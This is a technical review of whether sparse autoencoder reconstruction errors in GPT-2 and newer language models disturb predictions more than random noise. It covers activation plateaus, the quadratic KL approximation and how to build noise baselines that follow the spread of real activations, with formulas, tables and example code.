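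Riggs thought both results were probably correct. The SAE's reconstructions in this test had low cosine similarity to the layer's original output, and GPT-2's loss rises steeply once noise rotates that output far enough. The layer was also much less robust to noise than the others Riggs examined. Riggs proposed that SAEs may do better than noise when reconstructions are poor and worse when they are good, which is the case that matters more. One unusual layer isn't enough to establish this, and Riggs had not yet tested the residual stream, where Gurnee's main result was measured. The test does show that a KL ratio measured at one site and one size of error may not hold at others.

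Gurnee said the conclusions depended on replication and asked readers to repeat the test on their own models. Lee and Heimersheim repeated it later in 2024 and confirmed that SAE reconstructions change the predictions of GPT-2 small far more than isotropic noise does. They tested Bloom's SAEs as well as SAEs from Dan Braun and colleagues with several values of L0 at layer 6. Isotropic noise did much less harm in each case, so the gap is not peculiar to one set of SAEs. However, they used the same model and the same amount of text as Gurnee.

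No one appears to have published the same comparison for the residual stream of a newer model, or for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. The range of 2.2 to 4.5 comes from one small model and SAEs trained with a penalty that many later designs have dropped, so it would be risky to expect similar ratios elsewhere.

Giglemiani and colleagues ran a related test in GPT-2 small that suggests the errors are less serious. They moved one token's activation step by step toward another's and recorded the step at which the model's response changed most sharply. On average, this was about step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of that activation, and 52.5 when it was a random one. By this measure, reconstructions behave almost like real activations. However, the test is less sensitive to reconstruction error because most of the movement comes from the difference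 between the two tokens and only a small part from the SAE.

### Candidate explanations

Gurnee offered several hypotheses for the gap without claiming to know its cause. One is that the sparsity penalty makes SAEs leave out information that many tokens need. In GPT-2 small, the embeddings that encode a token's position span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active directions to represent position accurately. Other concepts tend to occur together. A passage about Central Park is also about New York City, New York State and the United States, and an SAE that has to be sparse may represent only some of these. A noisy version of all of them might harm the model's predictions less than an accurate version of a few.

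If this is right, the gap should narrow when an SAE is allowed to use more directions per token, and the errors should contain recognisable information. In line with this, Lee and Heimersheim later found that moving activations the same distance along the error directions of ordinary SAEs changed the model's predictions more when the SAEs were sparser. A commenter on Gurnee's post had suggested something similar, that SAEs find only some of the model's concepts and lose the others entirely. Gurnee agreed that this was probably part of the explanation, but noted that the cause could be too small a dictionary instead of the penalty.

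Other hypotheses concern the particular SAEs and the model. The SAEs may have needed longer training, in which case the gap should shrink as training continues. All of them had the same dictionary size and roughly the same L0, but some layers probably represent more concepts than others. If so, choosing both settings separately for each layer should reduce the differences between layers. Some concepts may not correspond to linear directions, in which case a gap should remain even with a larger dictionary and more training. The effect may also be specific to GPT-2, which only tests on other models can settle.

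The commenter who suggested that isotropic noise might be unusually harmless read the gap as tentative evidence for SAEs. If an SAE has learned the directions that later layers use but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along those directions and should do more harm than noise. The commenter proposed testing this by slightly changing the strengths of the active directions, without changing which ones are active, and comparing the effect with that of adding random noise of equal length to the reconstruction. If this explanation is right, the changed strengths should do more harm.

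Gurnee found the basic argument sensible but thought the 500-draw test was evidence against a simple version of it. If every SAE error fell along directions that matter, the SAE should always have been among the worst cases, but many of its errors were ordinary. The commenter admitted that the argument assumes the directions are correct, and that it was less clear what to expect when an SAE gets both directions and strengths wrong. Still, given this argument, we can't tell from a high KL ratio alone whether a dictionary is missing concepts or has found the right ones but measures them imprecisely.

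The remaining hypothesis, which Gurnee listed first, is that isotropic noise is a poor baseline because real activations don't spread evenly over all directions. Several commenters leaned towards this explanation, and one asked whether it was simply the answer. Jack Lindsey raised the same doubt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published the following month, about an experiment comparing the effect of rescaling individual dictionary directions with that of random perturbations of the same size. Lindsey wrote that isotropic noise is arguably a weak baseline, since the model may make little use of some dimensions.

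Gurnee's example is a stream of 1,000 dimensions in which most activations lie within the first 500 and the second 500 have little effect on the model's output. On average, half of the squared length of isotropic noise falls in the second 500, so noise of length ε has an effective length of about 0.71ε. An SAE trained on real activations would make most of its errors in the first 500. If the KL divergence grows with the square of the effective length, as it does for very small perturbations, the SAE's errors would cause twice as much divergence as noise of the same length, even without any special flaw in them.

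More generally, if the model uses a fraction f of the dimensions equally and ignores the others, the expected KL ratio under these assumptions is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{f\,\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{f}$$

A ratio of 2.2 would require the model to use about 45% of its 768 dimensions, and a ratio of 4.5 about 22%, or about 170 dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, confining the noise to the directions in which real activations vary should raise the floor and shrink the gap. Lee and Heimersheim tried this and found both effects, to a varying degree. The percentages are rough. If the KL divergence stays nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply, the noise's shorter effective length could keep it on the flat part while the SAE's error reaches the steep part, and the model would need to ignore far fewer dimensions to produce the same ratio.

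## How language models ordinarily respond to noise

As the norm of the noise increases, the KL divergence the noise causes stays nearly flat and then climbs. The noise floor is a single point on this curve, so how to interpret a KL ratio depends on how wide the flat part is and how steeply the curve rises after it. Both vary with the model, the layer and the direction of the perturbation.

### Activation plateaus

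Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested whether plateaus surround only the activations that the model produces. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text and changed only the last token's activation, at the input to layer 1. They started from either real activations or random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. From each starting point, they rotated the vector step by step toward a random direction, keeping its length constant.

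When the perturbation started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, but when it started from a random vector, the KL divergence rose immediately. Both were rotated toward another random activation (a choice of direction that has its own flaw), so the plateau must depend on where the perturbation starts.

A 40° rotation moves a vector of length 56, the typical length at that layer, by about 38, which is close to the distance of about 40 to 50 between two unrelated activations there. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 turns the activation by only 25.8°, so it would stay well inside the plateau if its error were no more harmful than these random directions. Heimersheim and Mendel found the model much less sensitive to isotropic noise than to directions that follow the covariance of real activations.

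They had predicted plateaus from a theory of how models compute. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions for these concepts (its "features") can't all be perpendicular. Each active feature then produces a small false signal along many others. A model that computes with such features must suppress these signals, or they would build up from layer to layer. A threshold could do this by blocking small signals and letting large ones through. On this account, a real activation has perhaps 100 active features out of 20,000, while a random perturbation changes the strengths of a great many features, each by too little to cross the threshold.

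Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their results might have a more trivial explanation, and part of the flatness does come from the KL divergence itself. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so it looks flat near zero. Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed activations just before the final step that turns them into token probabilities, with no layers left to correct the perturbation, and the KL curve still started flat and then rose steeply. They therefore preferred to measure the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. On that measure, the response near a real activation rises slowly and linearly before it jumps.

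Heimersheim and Mendel used the same measure for real and random starting points, so the choice of measure can't explain why the two behaved differently. But it is part of the reason a noise floor in KL divergence will look low at small error norms, even in a model with no tolerance for noise.

### Stable regions in other models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus in models from two newer families, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. At 50 points along the line, they measured how far the final-layer activation had moved from its original value.

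In the trained models, the output changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream is divided into stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, separated by narrow boundaries. The jump became steeper with model size and with training. In randomly initialised models the curve was almost a straight line, so models acquire stable regions during training.

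The regions seem to correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" but ended in "very" or "in", which call for different continuations. Moving between their activations produced the sharp jump. Another pair differed only in whether a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rose from a book, and the output changed at a roughly constant rate, as if both activations lay in the same region. The contrast between the pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

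Because of the trend with size, noise floors measured in GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, may not apply to larger models. If boundaries are sharper in a larger model, noise of a given relative length is more likely to have either almost no effect or a large one. However, the test doesn't measure a noise floor directly, because it moves activations toward other real activations rather than in random directions.

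Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. This exception matters because Google DeepMind's large public SAE collections are for Gemma models. Later experiments using rotations at layer 2 found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the test.

### How the layers produce a plateau

The later layers flatten the plateau gradually. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved activations between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and recorded the effect at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each additional layer. Starting later in the model left fewer layers to flatten the plateaus and gave a smoother curve. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpened the boundary somewhat more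 than late ones.

Small effects accumulate quickly across layers. If each layer shrank a small deviation by 10% relative to the distance between the two prompts' activations, 59% of the deviation would remain after 5 layers and 4% after 30. Deviations near the boundary would grow instead, because the layers move points on opposite sides of it further apart.

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus to the MLPs. When they froze the MLP outputs at their average over all the steps between the two prompts, so that the outputs no longer changed with the activation, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference. Plateaus also survived in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation. The tolerance for noise is therefore separate from the cancellation of changes in length, which requires normalisation.

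Models can tolerate disturbances much larger than an SAE's error at some layers and almost none at others. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. The middle layers were the most robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia models. Deleting a layer perturbs the residual stream by removing that layer's contribution, but this perturbation is far from random.

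GPT-2 may be unusual in how it handles disturbances. Lad and colleagues found it more robust than Pythia and suspected that one reason was dropout, a training method that randomly sets parts of a network's activations to zero. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found another difference. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the stream. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with near zero for unrelated vectors. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

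GPT-2 and Phi show no such pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues also suggest dropout as a possible reason. A perturbation that resembles the previous layer's output might therefore partly weaken at the next layer in Llama 3 but not in GPT-2. Nobody has tested this with SAE errors, so we don't know whether it would raise or lower the KL ratio. This possible difference is a good reason to measure the noise floor again in each model family.

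### Why a KL ratio doesn't carry over to other error sizes

Suppose the KL divergence stays at 0.01 until a perturbation reaches a certain length, then rises by 0.02 for each further unit of length. Suppose also that this plateau ends at a length of 30 in the SAE's error direction and 40 for random noise. These numbers are invented, but Lee and Heimersheim found a similar shape at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with a plateau followed by a roughly linear increase.

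| Error norm | KL along the SAE's error | KL of the noise | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 38 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |
| 45 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.2 |

The two directions are the same in every row, yet the ratio rises from 1 to 17 and then falls almost back to 1. A low ratio could mean that the error is no worse than noise, that both perturbations are too small to matter, or that both are so large that the head start of 10 units makes no difference. We need the KL divergences themselves to tell these cases apart.

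The falling half of the table is also relevant to Logan Riggs's proposal that SAEs compare worse with noise when their reconstructions are good. A difference in plateau width alone would produce that pattern, even if the quality of the error's direction stayed the same. But it wouldn't push the ratio below 1, which happened at the first attention layer of GPT-2 small.

Lee and Heimersheim found that the effect of moving along a direction can change sharply with length. Along the error directions of SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Someone who tested those directions only at a length of 30 would consider them nearly harmless. For ordinary SAEs at the same layer, the KL curves stayed close to those for noise with a realistic covariance.

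Averages over many tokens are smoother than the invented curves because each token has its own plateau. The KL ratio can depend mainly on how many tokens leave their plateaus. Suppose a token's KL divergence is 0.01 inside its plateau and 1 outside it. If noise pushes 10% of tokens out and the SAE pushes out 20%, the means are 0.109 and 0.208 and the KL ratio is 1.9, even though the SAE does no more damage than noise to any token that both push out. This could explain the mixed results of Gurnee's 500-draw test. Reporting the share of tokens above some fixed KL divergence alongside the mean would help show whether the ratio mainly reflects the number of tokens that leave their plateaus.

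Like the error norm, the layer affects where an SAE's error falls on the curve. Noise at an early layer passes through more MLPs that can flatten its effect, so it can be larger relative to the activation before it leaves the plateau. Two SAEs at different layers may therefore have the same relative error, but one may be on the plateau and the other past it. Differences in the KL ratio between layers, like those Gurnee found, don't necessarily mean that some SAEs are worse than others.

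### Perturbations spread over many features

If models suppress small signals along each feature separately, noise spread over many features should affect the output less than an error of the same length that falls on a few. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference by testing pairs of directions. At layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, they rotated activations toward each direction and toward mixtures of the two. For each, they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which the response at the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold. They used the median response over 30 short prompts and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses along the single directions.

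They describe the response R to a perturbation v as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

Each f_i is a unit-length direction, w_i is the model's sensitivity to it, and F maps the sum to the model's response, including the plateau and the jump. The exponent p determines how the response changes when a perturbation is divided among several directions. With p = 2 and equal weights, the sum over perpendicular directions is proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, by the Pythagorean theorem, so dividing it makes no difference. With a larger p, the largest component contributes disproportionately to the sum, so a perturbation divided among several directions must be longer than one along a single direction to leave the plateau.

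An exponent of 2 is too small for the error correction that the theory requires under superposition. With that exponent, the sum is a quadratic form, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions. A model with more features than dimensions therefore couldn't make all of its features more sensitive than their mixtures.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p to three kinds of candidate feature and three controls. Contrastive directions are average differences between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most.

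| Directions | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE dictionary directions | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average differences of randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, where the 95% confidence interval for mean p is 2.29 to 2.62. The interval for MELBO directions starts at 2.01. The contrastive result held in all six models tested, at other layers, and when the response was measured as KL divergence. As the contrastive directions were rotated toward random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

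The exponent p measures only how a pair of directions compares with its mixtures, because each direction is scaled by its own plateau-breaking angle before the fit. It does not measure sensitivity, so a direction with p near 2 can still have a large effect. Sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 in KL divergence between the least and most responsive directions.

We can use the formula to compare an error that falls on one feature with one spread evenly over n features. Assume that the features are perpendicular and equally weighted. A perturbation of length L along a single feature gives a sum of wL^p. If the same length is spread over n features, each receives L/√n, and the sum is

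$$n\,w\left(\frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^p = w\,L^p\,n^{1-p/2}$$

To restore the original sum, the spread-out perturbation must be longer by a factor of

$$n^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

For n = 100 and p = 2.3, this is 100^0.065 ≈ 1.35, so the spread-out perturbation has to be about 35% longer to have the same effect.

| Number of features | p = 2 | p = 2.2 | p = 2.3 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
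| 2 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 3.16 |

The experiments cover only the first row. They tested pairs of directions, for which the predicted difference at p = 2.3 is about 5%. The figure of 1.35 extrapolates from two features to 100, and the formula may not hold that far because real features overlap and have different weights. The true factor could also be larger than 1.35. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. If contrastive directions are similarly imprecise, the exponent for a model's real features would be above 2.3.

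A factor of 1.35 in length can still matter for the KL ratio. At equal length, spreading the perturbation over 100 features halves the sum (100^−0.15 ≈ 0.50). If the response were proportional to the sum, the concentrated error would do twice as much damage, which is close to the lowest ratio Gurnee found. The difference could be much greater near the edge of a plateau and would be hardly noticeable deep inside one. SAE errors probably fall between the concentrated and spread-out cases, because an SAE can misjudge the strengths of dozens of active directions at once and omit others.

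The exponents above 2 give some support to a suggestion in the comments on Gurnee's post that errors along directions the model uses do more harm than noise does. This support depends on the pattern in p, not on the theory behind it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training, or layers that push activations back toward a curved surface where natural activations lie.

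### Natural and synthetic activations

The random starting points in Heimersheim and Mendel's test had the same mean and covariance as natural activations but no plateaus. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that newer models also respond differently to such vectors than to natural activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, they compared how much 128 natural activations and Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance changed in length when passed through part of the model. The natural activations grew moderately, while the Gaussian vectors shrank at many layers. To shrink a vector, a layer must add something that points partly against it, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions.

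The change in length alone was enough to tell the two groups apart at some layers. The researchers measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group ranks above a randomly chosen member of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best layer scored 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Other layers scored much lower, including one in Llama at 0.555, so the change in length doesn't distinguish Gaussian activations at every layer.

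A second test examined how the output changed along the path between two activations. The path between two natural activations usually crossed a barrier, where a small step in the input caused a large change in the output. Pairs of Gaussian activations tended to share one region without a barrier. Barrier height separated natural from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.984. When Finlayson and colleagues followed synthetic activations through further layers, their growth gradually approached that of natural ones, as if the model were making them more like natural activations.

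Covariance therefore misses some of the structure that determines how a model responds. Replacing x with a fresh Gaussian vector would not give a valid noise floor, because it would remove the real activation around which the plateau forms. Adding covariance-matched noise to x avoids this problem, because the perturbation still starts from a natural activation. But the noise may not tend to move x toward other natural activations. An SAE that drops a concept could move x into a neighbouring region where the model makes a different prediction, while Gaussian noise of the same length might leave x in the original region.

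Building activations from an SAE's dictionary doesn't recover the missing structure either. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced each active dictionary direction in a real GPT-2 small activation with another that was active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. They also made a version that imitated the cosine similarities between the strongest direction and the others. Then they perturbed both kinds, along with real and Gaussian activations, and measured how far each could move before the final-layer activation changed by a fixed amount.

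The regions around real activations were the flattest. Those around the simple synthetic activations were the steepest, and those around the more careful synthetic ones were about as flat as those around Gaussian vectors. Yet moving a real activation toward a careful synthetic one caused a jump almost as early as moving it toward another real activation (on average at step 43.5 compared with 41.1), so a vector can resemble a real activation as the target of a perturbation and still lack the plateau that a real one has.

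Giglemiani and colleagues found a plateau around SAE(x) for real x, so the synthetic vectors, which did worse, probably failed because of how their directions were chosen and combined rather than because of errors the SAE introduced. A reconstruction keeps the combination of directions that the SAE found in x, including any dependence between them. This makes it less likely that reconstructions do harm simply by being a kind of vector the model can't process. But a plateau around SAE(x) only shows that the predictions are stable there. If the reconstruction error has moved the activation across a boundary, the model's prediction can be different and just as stable under further noise.

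## Building perturbations that follow the spread of real activations

If isotropic noise has too little effect because much of it falls in directions in which real activations hardly vary, noise with the same spread as real activations would be a fairer baseline. For small perturbations, we can calculate how much this change should raise the noise floor.

### The expected KL divergence of small perturbations

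Let δ be a perturbation, p the original probability of a token, and q its probability after the perturbation. When δ is zero, the KL divergence is zero, and so is its slope:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = -\sum_{\text{tokens}} p\,\nabla \ln q = -\sum_{\text{tokens}} \nabla q = -\nabla \sum_{\text{tokens}} q = 0$$

The second step holds because q equals p at that point, and the last because the probabilities always add up to 1. For small perturbations, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

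$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

F is the sensitivity matrix. For any direction u of length one, uᵀFu measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small step along u. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) gives this proof and shows that the error of the approximation grows with the cube of the perturbation's length, provided the later layers are smooth functions. The matrix itself is

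$$F = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right)J$$

where p is now the whole list of probabilities, and J (the Jacobian) contains the rates at which the model's final scores for each token change with x. Although J describes the later layers only as a linear map, F is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at δ = 0. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, the term for the network's own curvature is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero there.

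The average over random perturbations depends only on the matrix E[δδᵀ], because

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^\top F\,\delta] = \mathrm{tr}\left(F\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\right)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For isotropic noise of length ε in d dimensions, E[δδᵀ] is ε²/d times the identity matrix. For noise with the covariance Σ of real activations, scaled to a mean squared length of ε², it is ε²Σ/tr(Σ). The two noise floors are therefore

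$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{iso}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{cov}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

In practice, one rescales every draw to length ε rather than matching ε only on average. The second formula remains accurate if the variance in Σ is spread over many directions, because the draws then already have similar lengths.

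The ratio of the two floors is easiest to understand along the principal directions of Σ, the perpendicular directions that PCA finds. Let v_i be the variance of activations along direction i, and s_i the model's sensitivity to it. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cov}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{iso}}} \approx \frac{\text{mean of } v_i s_i}{(\text{mean of } v_i)(\text{mean of } s_i)}$$

If variance and sensitivity are unrelated, this ratio is 1, no matter how concentrated either is. Matching the covariance raises the floor only if the model is more sensitive in the directions where activations vary more.

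Suppose activations vary equally in a fraction g of the dimensions and not at all in the rest, and those dimensions account for a share h of the model's total sensitivity. The ratio is then h/g. When h is 1, the ratio is 1/g, which is the earlier formula 1/f with g in place of f. For example, the ratio is 2 if activations and sensitivity fill the same half of the dimensions.

| Dimensions in which activations vary (g) | Share of sensitivity they contain (h) | Ratio of floors |
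|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 22% | 100% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 45% | 4.5 |

The highest ratio that Gurnee found was 4.5. If the model is at all sensitive to perturbations outside the dimensions in which activations vary, this ratio requires activations to be confined to fewer than 22% of the dimensions, as in the last row.

### How concentrated the sensitivity is

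*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) examined F for individual contexts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of F, to estimate how many directions share the sensitivity. If k directions were equally sensitive and all others had no effect, the ratio would be k. The medians ranged from 23 directions in Qwen-2.5-7B to 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 1% of the stream's dimensions. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured effective rank, a similar count, in GPT-2 small and found medians between 2% and 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer.

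The harm from covariance-matched noise, relative to isotropic noise, depends on how much of the activations' variance falls in the sensitive directions, so these figures don't imply that it should be 100 times as large. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions change with the context. The noise doesn't depend on the context, so its floor depends on F averaged over all tokens, which is spread over more directions than F for any single token.

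An SAE's error depends on the token, so it could fall mainly in the directions that matter for the prediction at that token, even if the covariance of the errors over all tokens were proportional to Σ. The SAE would then do more harm than covariance-matched noise because of how its errors line up with their contexts. One could test for this by giving each token the error from a different token, rescaled to length ε, which keeps the errors' overall spread but breaks their connection to the context.

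Shafran and Geva also measured sensitivity, the square root of uᵀFu, along directions taken from real activations. They obtained each direction by subtracting the mean activation on neutral texts from the mean on texts about a given concept. The median sensitivity along these directions was 90.4% higher than along isotropic ones. For small perturbations of equal length, this would mean roughly 3.6 times the KL divergence (1.904²). However, these directions were chosen to isolate a concept, so ordinary variation between activations may have a weaker effect.

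### Where the approximation fails

Shafran and Geva compared the quadratic formula with the observed KL divergence along 64 isotropic directions, at 14 lengths from 0.3 to 128, and found close agreement. But agreement that looks close over such a wide range could still include errors of a factor of two, which would matter here.

The formula also makes two predictions that other experiments contradict. First, doubling the length of a perturbation should quadruple the KL divergence, but the curves that Lee and Heimersheim measured in GPT-2 small rise roughly linearly once they leave the activation plateau. Second, a perturbation and its opposite should do equal harm, since the two minus signs in δᵀFδ cancel. But in Jack Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, removing a dictionary direction from an activation did much more harm than doubling its strength, although the two changes are equal and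 opposite.

Both failures are likely at the size of typical SAE errors. F describes the model's response very close to x, and perturbations along two directions with the same sensitivity there can leave the plateau at different lengths. The formula explains why matching the covariance should raise the floor, but measuring the floor requires running the model.

### How to construct the noise

The table lists four ways to build a direction that follows the spread of real activations. In it, z is a vector drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations, and a and b are real activations from other texts.

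| Baseline | Direction |
|---|---|
| Covariance-matched difference | z − x |
| Covariance-matched mixture | z₁ − z₂ |
| Real-activation difference | a − x |
| Real-activation mixture | a − b |

Heimersheim and Mendel used the two differences, and Lee and Heimersheim introduced the two mixtures. In every case, one rescales the direction to length ε and adds it to x. In code, with `X` holding one real activation per row:

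```
mean       = X.mean(axis=0)
vals, vecs = eigh(cov(X))
root       = vecs * sqrt(maximum(vals, 0))

def gaussian():
    return mean + root @ randn(d)

a, b = two_random_rows(X)      # from texts other than that of x

cov_difference  = gaussian() - x
cov_mixture     = gaussian() - gaussian()
real_difference = a - x
real_mixture    = a - b

substituted = x + eps * direction / norm(direction)
```

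In the covariance-matched mixture, subtracting one draw from another cancels the mean, and the difference has the same distribution as √2 times a single draw of `root @ randn(d)`. One draw is enough because the last line rescales the direction.

The code uses an eigendecomposition because the more common Cholesky decomposition can fail when activations have no variance in some direction. Heimersheim and Mendel's setup has such a direction because the coordinates of every activation add up to zero. A sample with fewer activations than dimensions would cause the same problem. Giglemiani and colleagues estimated the covariance in GPT-2 small from 32,000 activations, about 42 for each dimension.

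Real-activation mixtures don't require an estimate of the covariance. If an activation is a constant offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions, the offset cancels in the difference between two of them:

$$a - b \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(a) - f_i(b)\right] d_i$$

Heimersheim and Mendel expected such a difference to contain a couple of hundred features, about half of them with negative strengths. Lee and Heimersheim don't expect the negative half to be as meaningful, because a negative strength for a feature that is absent from x may have no meaning in the model. A mixture could therefore disturb the model less than an error that adds the same number of features with positive strengths.

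Both mixtures have a covariance of 2Σ before rescaling, so the quadratic formula predicts nearly the same floor for both. Lee and Heimersheim found very little difference between them at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and both changed the model's predictions more than isotropic noise did. These results held when they increased the sample from 2 million to 15 million tokens.

The research update *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions* later used real-activation mixtures as the random baseline in three newer models, Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, on the grounds that they are a stronger baseline than isotropic vectors. In most cases, perturbing an activation along a single SAE dictionary direction had about the same effect as perturbing it along one of these mixtures. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Lee and Heimersheim found that every set of dictionary directions they tested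 had more effect than isotropic noise. The choice of baseline can therefore change conclusions about an SAE's dictionary as well as its errors.

### When a few activations dominate the covariance

A small number of extreme activations can make the covariance useless for describing ordinary variation. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations put 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 along one direction. In the median draw from a Gaussian with that covariance, about 94% of the squared length lies along this direction, but less than 0.3% of their SAEs' squared error did. Covariance-matched noise would then mostly test the model's response to a direction that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. The resulting floor could be too high or too low, depending on how sensitive the model is to that direction on ordinary tokens.

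Extreme values affect mixtures of real activations less than they affect the Gaussian if they occur only at the first token of each text. With sequences of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, and the other pairs are unaffected. The Gaussian, however, spreads the variance from these few tokens over all of its draws.

Leaving out the first position doesn't always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. It is therefore worth checking the largest eigenvalue of Σ before using the matrix. If one direction still dominates, it can be removed from the activations before estimating the covariance, much as Delisle and Tan do before training an SAE.

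Lee and Heimersheim don't report whether they included first tokens when computing the covariance. Their two mixtures agree closely at layer 6, which would be surprising if a single direction had dominated the Gaussian draws, but the same check is missing for other layers.

### Why differences from x are unfair

A step from x toward another activation adds some of that activation and subtracts some of x. Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that this makes both kinds of difference unsuitable for comparison with directions that don't subtract x.

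The effect is large. Let x̄ be the mean activation, r = x − x̄ the part that distinguishes x from the mean, and t = z − x̄ the same part of the other activation. Then

$$z - x = t - r$$

On average, t and r have the same squared length and are perpendicular, so about half of the squared length of t − r comes from its component along −r, which points toward the mean. A perturbation of length 43.6, as in the earlier example, would typically move x about 31 units toward the mean (43.6/√2). This would weaken everything specific to the current token, whichever activation the perturbation pointed toward. A mixture doesn't tend to move x toward the mean, because it is drawn without regard to x.

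At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that both differences changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did. In the forum version of the paper, Daniel Lee (2024) reports the same pattern at layer 2. But the gap there was minimal when Lee measured the distance between final-layer activations instead of KL divergence, so how much the flaw matters depends partly on the measure. Lee and Heimersheim connect the result to Lindsey's finding that removing a dictionary direction does more harm than doubling it.

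The flaw also casts doubt on an earlier result. Heimersheim and Mendel found that steps toward real activations left the plateau sooner than steps toward Gaussian ones, and took this as evidence that the model responds specially to real features. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap when they used differences, but it almost vanished when they used mixtures. They concluded that subtracting x had influenced the earlier result, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in that result.

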